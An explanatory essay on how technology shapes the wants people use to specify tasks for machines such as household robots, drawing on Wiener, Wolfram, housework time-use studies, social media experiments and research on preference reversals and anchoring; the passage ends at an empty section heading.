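# Can people specify what they want from machines when technology shapes their wants?

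## What is the problem, and in what sense is it circular?

To use a machine well, people have to specify what they want from it, including which tasks it should do and what counts as doing them properly. Economists, philosophers and artificial intelligence (AI) researchers have all worked on why this is difficult. One reason is that the machines people already own partly shape what they want, by changing how they spend their days, what they find tedious and what they regard as normal. People then use those wants to choose new technology.

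A household choosing chores for a robot is a simple example, and the choice is becoming a real one. In September 2026 the Californian company Figure published results for a humanoid robot that tidied living rooms, folded towels and made beds in 30 unfamiliar homes. The robot completed 56% of its trials by the company's own count, according to Market Business News' *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials*. That is well short of dependable housework, but a rival, 1X, already takes pre-orders for a $20,000 home robot.

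Suppose a family with such a robot on order writes down what it should do: unload the dishwasher, empty the tumble dryer and fold the towels, vacuum under the sofa, change the beds every Saturday. Almost every item depends on a machine. There are so many towels to fold because a washing machine makes it easy to take a clean one every other day, and weekly fresh sheets would look extravagant to someone who washed linen by hand. A family in 1900 might have started its list with carrying coal. The same parents would write a different list if they had different appliances, even if nobody had tried to change their minds.

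Surveys share this dependence. For *BEHAVIOR-1K* (2024), a set of test tasks for household robots, researchers asked 1,461 people in the United States what they wanted robots to do for them and had them score activities on a ten-point scale. The roughly 2,000 activities came from time-use surveys, which record how people already spend their time, and from WikiHow, a website of practical instructions. This is a sensible way to find out which existing chores people would like to be rid of, but it does poorly at discovering wants for things that no household does yet. *Why Automate This?* (2025) also points out that the ranking shows which tasks people want automated but not why.

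Economists call a person's wants "preferences", meaning how the person ranks options. The survey scores are stated preferences, meaning what people say they want. Revealed preferences are those an observer infers from people's choices, such as putting down a $200 deposit on 1X's robot. Household appliances shape both kinds. The family with the tumble dryer will say it wants the towels folded, and may well pay for that too.

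### The purpose put into the machine

The mathematician Norbert Wiener (1960) gave the classic warning about machines and purposes in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*. Wiener had founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in living things and machines. His first worry was that a fast machine may finish its task before its users understand what it is doing, so their criticism can come too late. People normally control things by feedback, which means they watch what happens and correct it. When a machine is too fast to watch, they have to get the instructions right before they start it.

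In many old stories about magic, people get the instructions wrong. In W. W. Jacobs's "The Monkey's Paw", a man wishes for £200 and receives it as compensation after machinery kills his son. Wiener added the example of a bottle factory owner who programs his factory for maximum productivity and goes bankrupt making bottles he can't sell, before he learns that he should have stopped six months earlier. Wiener also imagined a machine that learns strategy from a war game. If the rules for winning the game differ from what the country wants, the machine may win on points even though the country is lost. He advised making certain that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire".

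The people in these stories know what they want. The father wants money and a living son, and the factory owner wants a profit. The harm comes from instructions that don't match what they want. Wiener's advice therefore assumes that people have a purpose before they switch the machine on, and that they can check the purpose they put into the machine against it. He came close to questioning people's purposes themselves at the end of the article, where he wrote that a scientist must continually re-evaluate his belief that science serves his ends. But even there, Wiener treated the ends as fixed.

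AI researchers have since tried to avoid writing the purpose in by hand. In value learning, an AI system infers what people want from their behaviour, choices or words. This can help with a badly worded wish, because a system with enough examples could work out that the father would rather have his son. It also makes it more important to know where wants come from, because the system infers the purpose from data about people who already live with machines.

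### Goals from outside the machine

Stephen Wolfram, who founded the software company behind Mathematica, described technology in *AI & The Future Of Civilization* (2016) as a way of taking human goals and getting machines to carry them out. A forklift, for example, carries out the goal of moving a load. He argued that people can increasingly automate how a goal is carried out, but have no comparable way to automate inventing the goal. A year later, in *Stephen Wolfram Q&A* (2017), he repeated that the main human activity nobody can meaningfully automate is deciding "what we ultimately want to do".

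Wolfram's reason is that machines lack a history, not that they lack intelligence. He proposes, as a general principle rather than a proved theorem, that brains, weather systems and even some very simple programs perform computations of equivalent sophistication. On that view, a capable machine already has all the intelligence it needs. But human goals come from biological evolution, culture and each person's own past, whereas a machine has only the goal that someone gives it. The same account explains why purposes change. A thousand years ago people thought mostly about food and safety, and an hour on a treadmill would have seemed crazy to them.

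Wolfram returned to the subject after the release of ChatGPT, in *Will AIs Take All Our Jobs and End Human History—or Not?* (2023). He wrote that a computational system, once running, just follows its rules, and that the direction has to come from "outside the system". He also argued that automation could never cover everything people care about, because of an idea he calls computational irreducibility.

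People can predict some systems without working through every step. An astronomer, for example, can calculate where a planet will be in the distant future without following each orbit. For many other systems, the only way to find out what they will do is to go through every step, which takes as much work as letting them run. Wolfram counts human society among these, so people cannot foresee everything their automated arrangements will meet, and sooner or later something comes up that the arrangements do not cover. After engineers connected the world's computers, for instance, computer security became a new kind of work. Wolfram calls the edge of what the arrangements cover the "frontier". More directions are open there than any amount of computing could explore, and there is no theory for identifying the right one. People have to choose, and they do so on the basis of what their history has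 made them.

However, irreducibility is a claim about prediction, and it supports only part of this conclusion. If the claim is true, unforeseen choices will keep arising, but people may not be the ones who make them. Wolfram allows for this, writing that "something—or someone" will have to choose, and that people define what happens next if they are involved. Irreducibility also doesn't show that the wants people bring to the frontier are independent of the machines they have already built.

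Wolfram concedes that whether everything people want will one day arrive automatically depends on what they want, and on whether that "evolves with what technology has made possible". Later in the essay, he names increasing automation as one of the things that change people's sense of what they want to do. A pastime holds their interest while it is hard, and once it becomes too easy they take up something at a higher level. He expects robots to have a similar effect. If handling physical objects becomes cheap, people might start routinely putting up and dismantling houses, or come to expect far more ornate food.

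The concession invites an objection. If goals come from cultural history, they come partly from machines, because machines have long been part of that history. The treadmill is itself a machine, and many of its users don't need to walk much because they have cars and desk jobs. "Outside the system" fairly describes where one machine gets its goal on the day someone switches it on, but not where machines taken together get their goals over decades. Wolfram (2018), in *Stephen Wolfram Q&A*, came close to conceding this too when he said that what people are building amplifies the human condition and then "reflects back on us".

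Wolfram could reply that every want has causes, and that a preference for rice is no less a person's own because her parents cooked it. He writes that choices at the frontier go "through us" and use what we are. A woman whose habits were shaped partly by dishwashers still makes her own choices, and a dishwasher has no goal of its own to pass on to her.

This reply works well for dishwashers but less well for machines that give advice. In his 2016 talk, Wolfram compared the coming AI advisers to satellite navigation, and admitted that he had once followed his onto a pier in Boston Harbor. But a driver picks the destination before the device offers a route, and can see on arrival whether the route was any good. Wolfram's next example was an AI that knows what a diner will probably want from the menu. The diner may not have wanted any particular dish until the AI suggested one. Wolfram expects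 most people to follow such advice, and thinks it will probably be better than what they would have worked out themselves. If their tastes come to follow the advice, it is hard to know what "better" means. By 2023 he was imagining brain implants that could turn people into "puppets of the AI". Choices would still go through those people, even if the AI controlled what they chose.

The computer scientist David Bau (2026), in *The Art of Wanting*, reaches much the same conclusion as Wolfram by a different argument. For Bau, wanting something well means understanding what the choice implies, specifying it, and recognising afterwards whether the result is what one had in mind. AI may become very good at guessing people's goals, but he denies that its own wants could ever carry authority. He compares it to a houseplant, which grows towards the sun but is not consulted about urban planning. People's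 wants count, he argues, because people have to live with the consequences. Andy Jones, who works at the AI company Anthropic, objected that he too might be a plant growing towards the sun, and doubted that everyone has the rich inner process that Bau seemed to describe. Bau answered that his argument depended on having something to lose, not on anyone's inner life.

If Bau is right, people's wants keep their authority wherever they come from. This strengthens Wolfram's reply and settles who should decide, but not whether that person's wants are a good guide. Although Bau shares most of Wolfram's conclusion, he thinks machines can affect people's ability to want, and so how well their wants guide them. He writes that designers can build AI that "dulls our ability to want" or AI that sharpens people's ability to comprehend a complex world and take responsibility for what they want.

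### Which difficulty is circular?

People can struggle to tell a machine what they want for quite different reasons, and most of them involve no circle.

Sometimes a person already has a want but finds it hard to put into words. Bau imagines a traveller who asks to get from Boston to Los Angeles by tomorrow as cheaply as possible, however uncomfortable the trip. The cheapest way is to cut her up and send her by overnight parcel, because she did not say that she wanted to arrive alive. Wolfram had a milder version of this problem when writing exercises for a programming textbook. He knew exactly which code he wanted from the reader but could not find the English to ask for it. Wiener's factory owner is another example. These are failures of communication, and examples, follow-up questions and a chance to correct the machine reduce them because the person can compare the result with what she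 already wanted.

In other cases, people form a want only when someone asks about it. A survey respondent who has never thought about robots and feasts may come up with a rating of seven for "cook a large feast" on the spot. Psychologists call this a constructed preference, and a different wording might have produced a five. This is a reason to be wary of the rating, but it isn't circular, because no robot helped produce the rating that people will later use to judge the robot.

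A want is circular when the process meant to satisfy it also produces it. Suppose the family's robot arrives and works. Fresh sheets now take no effort, so the family starts changing the beds every day, and within a year everyone finds two-day-old sheets unpleasant. If a neighbour asks whether the robot was worth the money, the parents say yes, because it keeps up with the beds so well. They are right that the robot satisfies the want, but it also gave them the want. Economists call such a preference endogenous, which means that a market, tool or institution partly produces the preference, and people then judge the thing that produced it by how well it satisfies them. Follow-up questions would have saved the traveller to Los Angeles, but they don't help here, because the family can already describe its want clearly and holds it sincerely.

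Set out in order of time, the loop runs as follows:

1. The tools a household has now shape what it wants. With a washing machine, it wants clean sheets every week.
2. Those wants guide its choice of the next tool. It buys a robot that makes beds.
3. The new tool shapes its later wants. It comes to want clean sheets every day.
4. The household uses these later wants to judge the robot, and again to choose whatever replaces it.

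A little notation makes the structure exact. Let Wₜ stand for a person's wants at time t, Tₜ for the tools she lives with, and Xₜ for everything else that acts on her wants, such as biology, upbringing, income and neighbours. Let Cₜ stand for what engineers can build at that time and what it costs. Then

Wₜ₊₁ = f(Wₜ, Tₜ, Xₜ)

Tₜ₊₁ = g(Wₜ₊₁, Cₜ₊₁)

The first line means that tomorrow's wants depend on today's wants, today's tools and the rest of life. The second means that people choose tomorrow's tools based on those wants, from what is available. Wants depend on earlier wants and tools, never on themselves at the same moment, so the two lines describe a feedback loop over time, without contradiction or circular definition.

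The problem appears when someone asks whether the robot was a good purchase. Spending $20,000 on daily fresh sheets was silly given what the family wanted beforehand, but obviously right given what it wants now. Both judgements are sincere, and they differ because of the robot. This may defeat the attempt to specify what people want, or it may only oblige them to keep revising the specification. The answer depends largely on how strongly T acts in the first equation compared with X. If tools barely changed people's wants, the family's list would stay fairly stable, and Wiener's warning would cover nearly the whole problem.

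## How do tools change what people want?

The simplest way for a tool to change people's wants is to give them something new to want. In *Autonomous Technology*, the political theorist Langdon Winner (1977) mentions the automatic garage door opener, which nobody wanted before there were cars and garages. Winner did not call such wants false. A man who says he absolutely must have an opener really does want one, but he would not want it without the machines around him.

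This case is easy to describe as a change in means alone. Perhaps the man always disliked getting out of his car in the rain, and the opener is just a new way to stay dry. Cases are harder to describe this way when people's idea of what is good enough also seems to change. Housework is the best documented example.

### Why appliances did not cut the hours

Between 1920 and 1960, American households replaced the washboard, the broom, the icebox and the coal stove with machines. Yet the sociologist Joann Vanek reported in *Time Spent in Housework* (Scientific American, 1974) that women without paid jobs spent as much time on housework as such women had some 50 years earlier. Her early figures came from studies in which thousands of women, many of them on farms, kept seven-day diaries of their activities. In *Time Spent in Home Production in the 20th Century* (2008), the economist Valerie Ramey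 used those studies to calculate an average of about 52 hours of housework a week.

The historian Ruth Schwartz Cowan gave the fullest explanation in her 1983 book *More Work for Mother* and a later article in *Invention & Technology*, "Less Work For Mother?". Her clearest example is laundry. The average housewife spent 5.8 hours a week on it in 1925 and 6.2 hours in 1964, even though a machine now did the scrubbing, because families were washing far more. Men gave up detachable collars and cuffs, so the whole shirt had to be washed. Housewives began putting two fresh sheets on the bed each week instead of moving the top sheet to the bottom and adding one clean one. Teenagers started changing their underwear every day. Cowan estimated that by the 1980s a housewife washed about ten times the weight of laundry her mother had.

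Higher standards are only part of Cowan's explanation. Many families had employed a laundress or sent their washing out, and the electric washer brought that work back into the home. Servants were also becoming scarcer. Her figures work out to about one for every 11 households in 1910 and one for every 17 in 1920. The car added driving to housewives' work. As more of them learned to drive, grocers and bakers stopped delivering and doctors stopped making house calls. According to one expert she quotes, by 1974 women were spending about a full working day each week on the road and in shops, compared with less than two hours in the 1920s.

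A housewife who wanted a car because the grocer no longer delivered may have had the same tastes as her mother. Her surroundings had changed, partly because of other people's cars. A tool can therefore change what people want to buy without changing what they care about. For the same reason, the total hours of housework are a poor measure of how far appliances changed people's wants, and the growing amount of laundry is better evidence.

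Researchers have also disputed how many hours housewives worked. The economic historian Stanley Lebergott claimed that their work fell by about 42 hours a week between 1900 and 1966. Ramey traced his figure to two mistakes. He counted the hours of servants and other family members as the housewife's own, and he treated a social activist's hypothetical example as data. Ramey estimates that married women without jobs did 58 hours of housework a week in 1900 and 52.5 in 1960. Having fewer young children and more education accounts for the whole decline. In the 1920s diaries, women with electricity and plumbing did about as much housework as women without them. Ramey also cites a 1943 study in Mississippi, in which black and white homemakers both spent around 53 hours a week on housework, even though most of the black families had no indoor water supply.

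After 1965, however, housewives' weekly hours of housework fell by eight within a decade, mainly because they spent less time on cooking and clothes, and by 2005 the total was 45. Cowan's claim that little had changed even by 1980 is therefore wrong. Ramey wonders whether frozen dinners, dishwashers and polyester saved time when the vacuum cleaner had not, but she also mentions the contraceptive pill and the women's movement, and does not settle on a cause.

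In *Housework now takes much less time*, Gershuny and Harms (2016) set out to refute Vanek. They recovered many of the original diaries from the US National Archives and matched more than 93% of the diarists to census records. They found that the time women spent cooking and cleaning fell continuously over 85 years, while time spent on childcare and shopping grew and offset part of the decline. They attribute most of this to changes in household behaviour, partly because of labour-saving machines, rather than to smaller families or paid jobs.

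The two accounts conflict less than they appear to. Ramey also found that housewives in the 1960s spent less time on food and clothing than those of the 1920s, and more on looking after people, shopping and travelling. An 85-year comparison includes the steep fall after 1965, which Vanek could not have seen. How much of the change appliances caused is still disputed. Vanek's finding looks roughly right for full-time housewives' total hours up to the mid-1960s, but it looks wrong as a general rule about machines and housework.

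### Habit

Economists can test what happens when people give up social media, an experiment historians cannot run with a family's washing machine. For *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (2020), Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues paid people to deactivate Facebook for the four weeks before the 2018 US midterm elections. They recruited 2,743 users through advertisements that did not mention the subject, and asked each for the smallest payment they would accept to do without Facebook for that time. About 61% named a sum below $102. The researchers randomly assigned these users to a treatment group, which received $102 to deactivate, or a control group, which was not paid to deactivate. They checked public profiles to verify deactivation, and over 90% of the treatment group complied.

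Deactivation freed an average of 60 minutes a day. People also spent less time on other websites and apps, and more time watching television alone and seeing friends and family. They knew less about the news and held less polarised political views. Their well-being improved slightly, by 0.09 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely scores spread). That is 25% to 40% of the usual effect of therapy and self-help programmes.

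Several weeks after the four weeks without Facebook ended, the treatment group reported using the app for about 11 minutes a day less than the control group, a difference of 22%. To see whether people also valued Facebook less, Allcott and colleagues asked everyone, before the experiment and again after the first four weeks, how much money they would want for a *second* four weeks without it. After accounting for changes in the control group's answers, they found that time away from Facebook reduced people's valuation of it by up to 14%.

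People who stopped using Facebook wanted it somewhat less afterwards, though they still wanted it a good deal. Some 80% of the treatment group agreed that the break had been good for them, yet they still asked for fairly large sums to repeat it. The researchers could not tell whether a habit had weakened or whether people had discovered that life without Facebook was better than they expected. If they had discovered this, their wants may not have changed at all, because they had only corrected a mistake about how to satisfy them. The experiment also left out the people who valued Facebook most, since anyone who asked for $102 or more to stop using it was not assigned to a group.

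Two of the same economists measured habit more directly in a second experiment in 2020. In *Digital Addiction*, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2022) recruited about 2,000 American adults with Android phones and installed an app that recorded their screen time. They focused on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers. One randomly chosen group was paid $2.50 for each hour they cut from their use of these apps over three weeks. They cut it by 56 minutes a day, or 39%. After the payments stopped, they still used the apps for 19 minutes a day less than the control group over the next three weeks, and 12 minutes less over the three weeks after that. This lasting but fading effect is what one would expect if using an app today increases the desire to use it tomorrow.

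The researchers also gave a randomly chosen group a way to set daily limits on their own apps. Nobody paid them to use it, but 78% set limits strict enough to restrict their use and kept using them until the end of the experiment. Their screen time fell by 22 minutes a day, or 16%. This suggests what economists call a self-control problem, in which people consume more than they would have chosen in advance. Using a model fitted to the results of this second experiment, Allcott and colleagues estimated that such problems cause 31% of the use of these apps, or about 48 minutes a day. This estimate is higher than 22 minutes because the apps are habit-forming, so unintended use today makes further use more likely tomorrow.

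The 31% estimate depends on assumptions about how fast habits fade and how demand responds to price. It also comes from volunteers studied as the coronavirus pandemic was beginning. The economists' June 2026 policy brief, *Digital addiction*, still gives the share as about one-third, based on the same 2020 experiment. Even if the true share is half that, phone records are an unreliable guide to what people want, because they include time people would rather not have spent.

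### Attention and what counts as a good result

Tools also influence which parts of a situation people notice. In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) collect work on this from a long tradition in philosophy and psychology. The psychologist James Gibson, for example, argued that people see their surroundings partly in terms of what they can do with them, so a new tool changes what they see. Kanwal and Tran infer that tools change what people want by changing what they can do. This is plausible, but the work they cite is mostly about attention and behaviour, and the inference to lasting wants is their own.

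Standardised tests show how a measuring tool can change what people aim for. Winner described the American college entrance examinations of the 1970s, which a computer marked by reading pencilled squares, so it could not mark essays. Final-year pupils spent much of their time practising the kinds of question it could mark, and teachers told officials at the testing organisation that schools would stop valuing writing if the test did not require it. Nobody had decided that writing mattered less. Winner's evidence is an official's remark and a widespread worry about pupils' writing, so it illustrates the mechanism but does not show how large the effect was.

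The Dutch philosopher Peter-Paul Verbeek has a general account of such effects, which he calls technological mediation. He argues that technologies help to shape both how the world appears to people and how they act in it, so people and their purposes are never quite separate from the tools they use. Ultrasound in pregnancy is one of his main examples. A scan presents the fetus as a possible patient, and expectant parents have to decide what to do if it finds an abnormality. Declining the scan also becomes a choice. Parents in 1950 had no such scan, so they could not have wanted to know its result or to avoid knowing it.

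Verbeek and Olya Kudina applied this account to privacy in a 2019 article about Google Glass, a pair of spectacles with a small display and a camera. They studied online discussions of the device to see how people worked out what privacy meant once it existed. A stranger filming with a phone usually has to hold it up, so the people around him can see this and object, but a stranger wearing Glass could film them while simply looking at them. Someone who had thought of privacy mainly as a matter of who holds her records might then start to care whether she can talk in a café without being on camera. If she is later asked whether Glass respects privacy, she will answer with an idea of privacy that Glass helped her to form.

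Kudina and Verbeek connected this with a problem that the British academic David Collingridge described in 1980. While a technology is still easy to change, people do not know what its effects will be, and by the time they know, it is hard to change. Kudina and Verbeek added that people also do not know early on which values they will later use to judge it. The case of the household and its bed-making robot is similar, but it involves a taste for clean sheets rather than a moral value. But online comments are weak evidence that a value has changed. The woman in the café may always have cared about not being watched, and Glass may only have given her a new reason to mention it.

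### Changing morals

Philosophers use the term "technomoral change" for the way technology and morality alter each other over time. Tsjalling Swierstra developed the idea with colleagues, partly to criticise forecasts that imagine future technology in detail but assume that people will judge it by today's morals. John Danaher and Henrik Skaug Sætra later classified the ways technology changes morality. It can add options or make a decision more or less burdensome. It can create new relationships, or change what people in a relationship expect from each other and who has more power. It can also change how people perceive a situation, through new information or new metaphors.

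Mobile phones have changed what people expect of their friends. When people had only a telephone in the hall, a friend who did not answer was probably out. Once everyone carries a phone, a day's silence can seem rude. People who feel slighted know what they want, and they may well want a phone that makes it easier to reply. But they now judge friends by a standard that the hall telephone could not have supported. Moral standards like this one are harder to set aside than tastes when someone asks whether a technology has been good for people, because many people would use those standards to answer.

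### When ends follow means

Winner called the general pattern "reverse adaptation", which he defined as "the adjustment of human ends to match the character of the available means". He contrasted it with the usual picture of tool use, in which a person starts with an end, picks a means, uses it and judges the result by the original end. He thought such tool use was the exception in a society of large technical systems, where most people encounter a technology only as consumers of what it produces.

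Reverse adaptation can begin when people attach a general end to a particular machine. The wish to get about becomes a wish to own a car, and then a wish for the motorways that make the car useful. Standards that suit machines can also spread to the rest of life. Winner's example is the 1970s fashion for speed-reading courses, which judged reading by words per minute. A reader who stops to think about a sentence does badly by that measure, even if she is reading in order to think.

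Winner also argued that the organisations that run large systems deliberately produce the wants they serve. Power companies in the 1970s spent millions advertising electrical luxuries while warning of an energy crisis. After reaching the Moon, NASA looked for new missions to keep its staff and equipment together. In these cases people's wants change because an organisation intends them to, whereas nobody planned the growth in laundry that Cowan describes.

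Winner anticipated the objection that people's needs have always depended on what was available. He agreed, but argued that deliberate, planned stimulation of need had become much greater than in any earlier period. He may be right, but he offered examples rather than measurements, and a company's effort to create a want is not evidence that it succeeded. His account is more convincing about what can happen than about how often it does.

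### Perhaps tastes never changed

The economists George Stigler and Gary Becker published the main objection to this way of thinking in the same year as Winner's book. In "De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum", they argued that economists should treat tastes as stable over time and similar between people, and should explain changes in behaviour by changes in prices, incomes, skills and information. In their view, people who attribute a change in behaviour to changed tastes have stopped looking for an explanation.

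Their argument depends on separating what people buy from what they ultimately care about. A household does not care about detergent, but it does care about cleanliness. Let Z stand for the things it ultimately cares about, such as cleanliness, health or the enjoyment of music. The household makes these from bought goods x, hours of its own time h, and a stock of skill and knowledge S:

Z = F(x, h, S)

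Stigler and Becker write a household's satisfaction as U(Z), where Z is the things it produces for itself, such as musical enjoyment, and they hold U fixed. Suppose a man listens to a lot of opera. His S, the skill at appreciating music that he has built up, grows. He then enjoys each hour more, so he goes more often. He seems to have acquired a taste for opera. On their account, he always wanted musical enjoyment, and practice has made opera a more efficient way for him to produce it.

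This explains more of the housework case than one might expect. Ramey modeled a household with fixed tastes that uses machines and its own time to produce cleanliness and meals. When machines get cheaper, the household needs fewer hours for any given level of cleanliness, but it also chooses more cleanliness because cleanliness now costs less. Which effect is larger depends on how easily machines can replace hours, which economists measure by the elasticity of substitution, ε. The household shifts time from housework to paid work if ε is greater than 1, and from paid work to housework if ε is less than 1.

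If ε is exactly 1, the hours stay the same. If machines and time also contribute equally, halving the cost of machines leads the household to use twice as many for the same hours and get about 41% more cleanliness. This is roughly what happened with laundry, and it requires no change in tastes. Ramey therefore denies that there is a paradox. New information can also raise standards without changing tastes. Ramey cites the economic historian Joel Mokyr, who argued that standards rose because housewives learned that clean homes and good food kept their families healthy.

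Stigler and Becker's account also explains the garage door opener, the car that replaced the grocer's van, and the Facebook users who learned that they could enjoy life without it. It is harder to apply to the speed reader. If she used to read to reflect and now judges a book by how fast she finished it, her utility function U itself seems to have changed, though Stigler and Becker could still say that she always wanted to feel accomplished and has found an easier way to do so.

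If only prices mattered, people would return to their old behaviour as soon as the old price returned, but the phone users in *Digital Addiction* did not. A defender of fixed tastes can explain the delay by adding a stock of past use to the model, much like the opera lover's skill. Becker did this in later work with Kevin Murphy on addiction. But then participants who knew that using Instagram now would make it harder to stop later should have started cutting down as soon as Allcott and colleagues told them, three weeks ahead, that the payments were coming. Participants predicted their habits accurately but hardly acted on the prediction. Their early reduction was only 12% of what the researchers' model implies for fully attentive people. This is evidence against addiction models that assume far-sighted consumers. It does not show that tastes changed, since the researchers' model also keeps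 a fixed utility function and explains the result by inattention.

A better test would take a tool away after people had got used to it, while keeping income, prices and information the same. For example, researchers could lend some families a bed-making robot for a year and then take it back. If the families immediately went back to changing the sheets weekly, the robot had only saved them effort. If they kept changing them every day by hand, saved effort could not explain it. Neither could acquired skill, because the robot had been doing the work. Stigler and Becker could still say that the families had built up a stock of habit, but this is just another name for a changed taste unless someone can measure that stock separately from the behaviour it is supposed to explain.

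Which of the two accounts is right affects how the family should judge its $20,000 robot. If the family's tastes were fixed, its opinions before and after the purchase can be judged by the same standard, and where they conflict, at least one rests on a mistake or missing information. If the robot changed the family's tastes, both opinions may be fully informed, and more information will not resolve the conflict.

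## Do people have settled wants that could be written down or inferred?

Both accounts, that the robot changed the family's tastes and that it changed only the family's costs, assume that the family has a definite ranking at any given moment. So does anyone who writes a robot a list of chores or builds a robot to work out the list by watching. Under this assumption, the ranking exists before anyone asks about it, and different ways of asking should uncover the same one. If a mother would rather have the robot vacuum than iron, she should choose vacuuming when offered both and be willing to pay more for it. Kanwal and Tran argue that much AI research makes this assumption without stating it. Psychologists have tested it since around 1970, mostly with gambles and small purchases, because people can easily put a price on them.

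### Choosing and pricing

Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, asked 173 male students to choose between pairs of imaginary bets. One pair was:

- a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1
- a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2

On average the two bets pay almost the same, $3.95 and $3.94. About an hour later, the students saw each bet on its own and named the lowest price they would accept for a ticket to play it. A student who prefers the safer bet should ask more for it. But 127 students (73%) asked more for the long shot every time they had chosen the safer bet over it. The opposite mistake was rare, and 83% of students never made it. Careless answers would have produced roughly as many mistakes in each direction.

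Lichtenstein and Slovic's explanation is that people price a bet by starting from the amount they could win and adjusting it downwards, usually by too little. When they compare two bets, they have no such starting point. A second experiment with 49 pairs supported this. The size of the prize affected only people's prices, and the size of the possible loss affected only their choices. One student said his view of the long shot had changed because "it wasn't being compared with something".

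Lichtenstein and Slovic then ran the experiment with a roulette wheel, real winnings and 14 students, whom they instructed at length. Eleven still reversed at least once. One student they interviewed had three times chosen a 35 in 36 chance of winning 400 points over an 11 in 36 chance of winning 1,600, but he finally priced the safer bet at 400 points and the long shot at 550. Someone could sell him the long shot for 550, let him swap it for the bet he preferred, and buy that one back for 400, making a profit of 150 points each time they repeated the cycle. Of the 11 students, six changed an answer after a little persuasion and three only after the researchers explained this trick. Two refused to change anything and insisted that their answers showed how they really felt.

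The finding has held up well. In *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling*, Lichtenstein and Slovic repeated it in Las Vegas, where they also found reversals for bets that lose money on average. The economists David Grether and Charles Plott suspected that poor incentives or confusion explained the result, but they found reversals in their own experiments too. According to *Do Preference Reversals Disappear When We Allow for Probabilistic Choice?*, their 1979 article drew economists' attention to the problem.

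Psychologists take preference reversals as evidence that people construct their preferences, at least partly, in response to the question they are asked. Suppose one company asks families to choose between two household robots, and another asks them what each robot is worth. The two companies could build different robots for the same families.

### Arbitrary prices and swapped photographs

In *Coherent Arbitrariness* (2003), Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec made a stronger claim about prices, that an arbitrary number can change how much people will pay. They showed 55 business students ordinary products and asked whether they would buy each one for the last two digits of their social security number in dollars. The students then stated the most they would pay, knowing that they might have to buy something. Those whose digits were in the top fifth offered an average of $56 for a cordless keyboard,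 compared with $16 for those in the bottom fifth. Psychologists call this anchoring, because people's estimates move towards a number they have just considered.

The students' prices were also orderly, in that more than 95% offered more for the keyboard than for a trackball. Ariely and colleagues concluded that people may have no definite price in mind until something prompts one, and may then keep later prices consistent with it. An economist who saw only the later prices would think they came from a settled preference.

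The researchers also wanted to know whether the students were just unsure what they were buying. They played 132 people an unpleasant 30-second noise, then asked some whether they would listen again for 10 cents and others whether they would for 50 cents. Everyone then named a price for hearing more of it. Over nine rounds, people who had first been asked about 10 cents wanted an average of 40 cents, and those who had been asked about 50 cents wanted 60. They had all heard the noise before pricing it, and the gap did not close with experience.

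Other researchers have had trouble reproducing such large effects. Fudenberg, Levine and Maniadis (2012), in *On the Robustness of Anchoring Effects in WTP and WTA Experiments*, repeated the shopping experiment in a laboratory with similar goods. For five of the six goods, people with the highest random numbers set selling prices only 1.1 to 1.4 times those of people with the lowest. When asked for buying prices instead, people with the highest numbers offered slightly less for most of the goods. The prices people gave for lotteries showed no anchoring. When Maniadis and others repeated the noise experiment in 2014, the effect was again much weaker. *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, which combines 2,601 results, finds a large effect across judgments of all kinds, but a small or absent one when the anchor is a random number or people have money at stake. The keyboard experiment used random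 numbers and real money, so $16 and $56 are probably an extreme case. The evidence for preference reversals is much firmer.

A third line of research tests whether people recognise their own choices. In 2005 Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face they found more attractive. They then handed over the chosen photograph and asked for reasons, but on some trials they used a card trick to hand over the rejected one instead. People noticed about 13% of these swaps at the time, and about a quarter when the count included everyone who later claimed to have suspected something. Many gave reasons that could not have guided their choice. One man said he liked earrings, though the woman he had actually chosen wore none. The researchers called this choice blindness. They later ran a similar test on supermarket shoppers tasting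 jam and smelling tea, who noticed no more than a third of the swaps.

People may miss a swap because they trust the experimenter or remember faces badly, so choice blindness does not prove that they had no preference when they chose. But it does make their explanations a poor check on what they wanted. The same group also found that people who had accepted a swapped face tended to choose it when they saw the pair again. Similarly, a household assistant that orders the wrong detergent and calls it "your usual choice" might lead someone to choose that detergent in the future.

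### Does practice reveal a settled want?

In 1996 Plott proposed the discovered preference hypothesis, which holds that people's first answers to an unfamiliar question are often impulsive, but that with practice, feedback and a reason to care, they find out what they wanted all along. If so, a person's confused first bids for a gamble are weak evidence of what she prefers. Plott therefore did not conclude from his own experiments that people lack preferences.

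Some evidence supports him. James Cox and Grether reported, also in 1996, that reversals became less common when people bid repeatedly for the same gambles in an auction with real money. Fudenberg and colleagues note that a defender of standard economics could expect people with enough experience of common goods to have fairly fixed preferences for them, and the weak effects they found for familiar goods fit that view.

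However, people in an auction also see what others bid, and may copy them. If practice uncovers a preference that was already there, people who start from different numbers should end up at the same price. Ariely and colleagues tested this by auctioning the unpleasant noise to small groups. Over nine rounds, the bids moved closer together within each group, but the groups did not move closer to each other. Groups first asked about $1 demanded an average of $2.11 for a minute of noise, while groups first asked about 10 cents demanded 67 cents. Nine rounds is not long, and the later failures to find strong anchoring count against this experiment too. But it shows that consistent answers alone do not confirm Plott's hypothesis.

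Even in these experiments, some wants were stable. Almost everyone preferred the keyboard to the trackball, whatever their social security number. People who named very different prices for the noise also ranked it about equally annoying when they compared it with missing a bus or having a blood test. People's rankings of familiar things seem to stay stable even when the prices they name vary, especially if one option is clearly better.

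Broad values probably last longer still. Kanwal and Tran separate passing wants, practical goals, commitments tied to a person's identity, and abstract values such as security and benevolence. They cite research finding that these abstract values are fairly persistent and similarly organised across cultures, though they also cite Ronald Inglehart's finding that values shift between generations. But a value settles few specific choices. Two families can both care deeply about their children's health and disagree about whether that requires clean sheets every day.

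So the family that has ordered a robot can safely write down that it must not hurt the baby, and that clean plates are better than dirty ones. The family can probably also say which of two familiar chores it hates more, if the difference is large. Its answers will be less reliable if it tries to state how much money, noise or lost privacy a made bed is worth, because the wording of a question has the most influence when people have to trade off unlike things.

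### Inferring wants from behaviour

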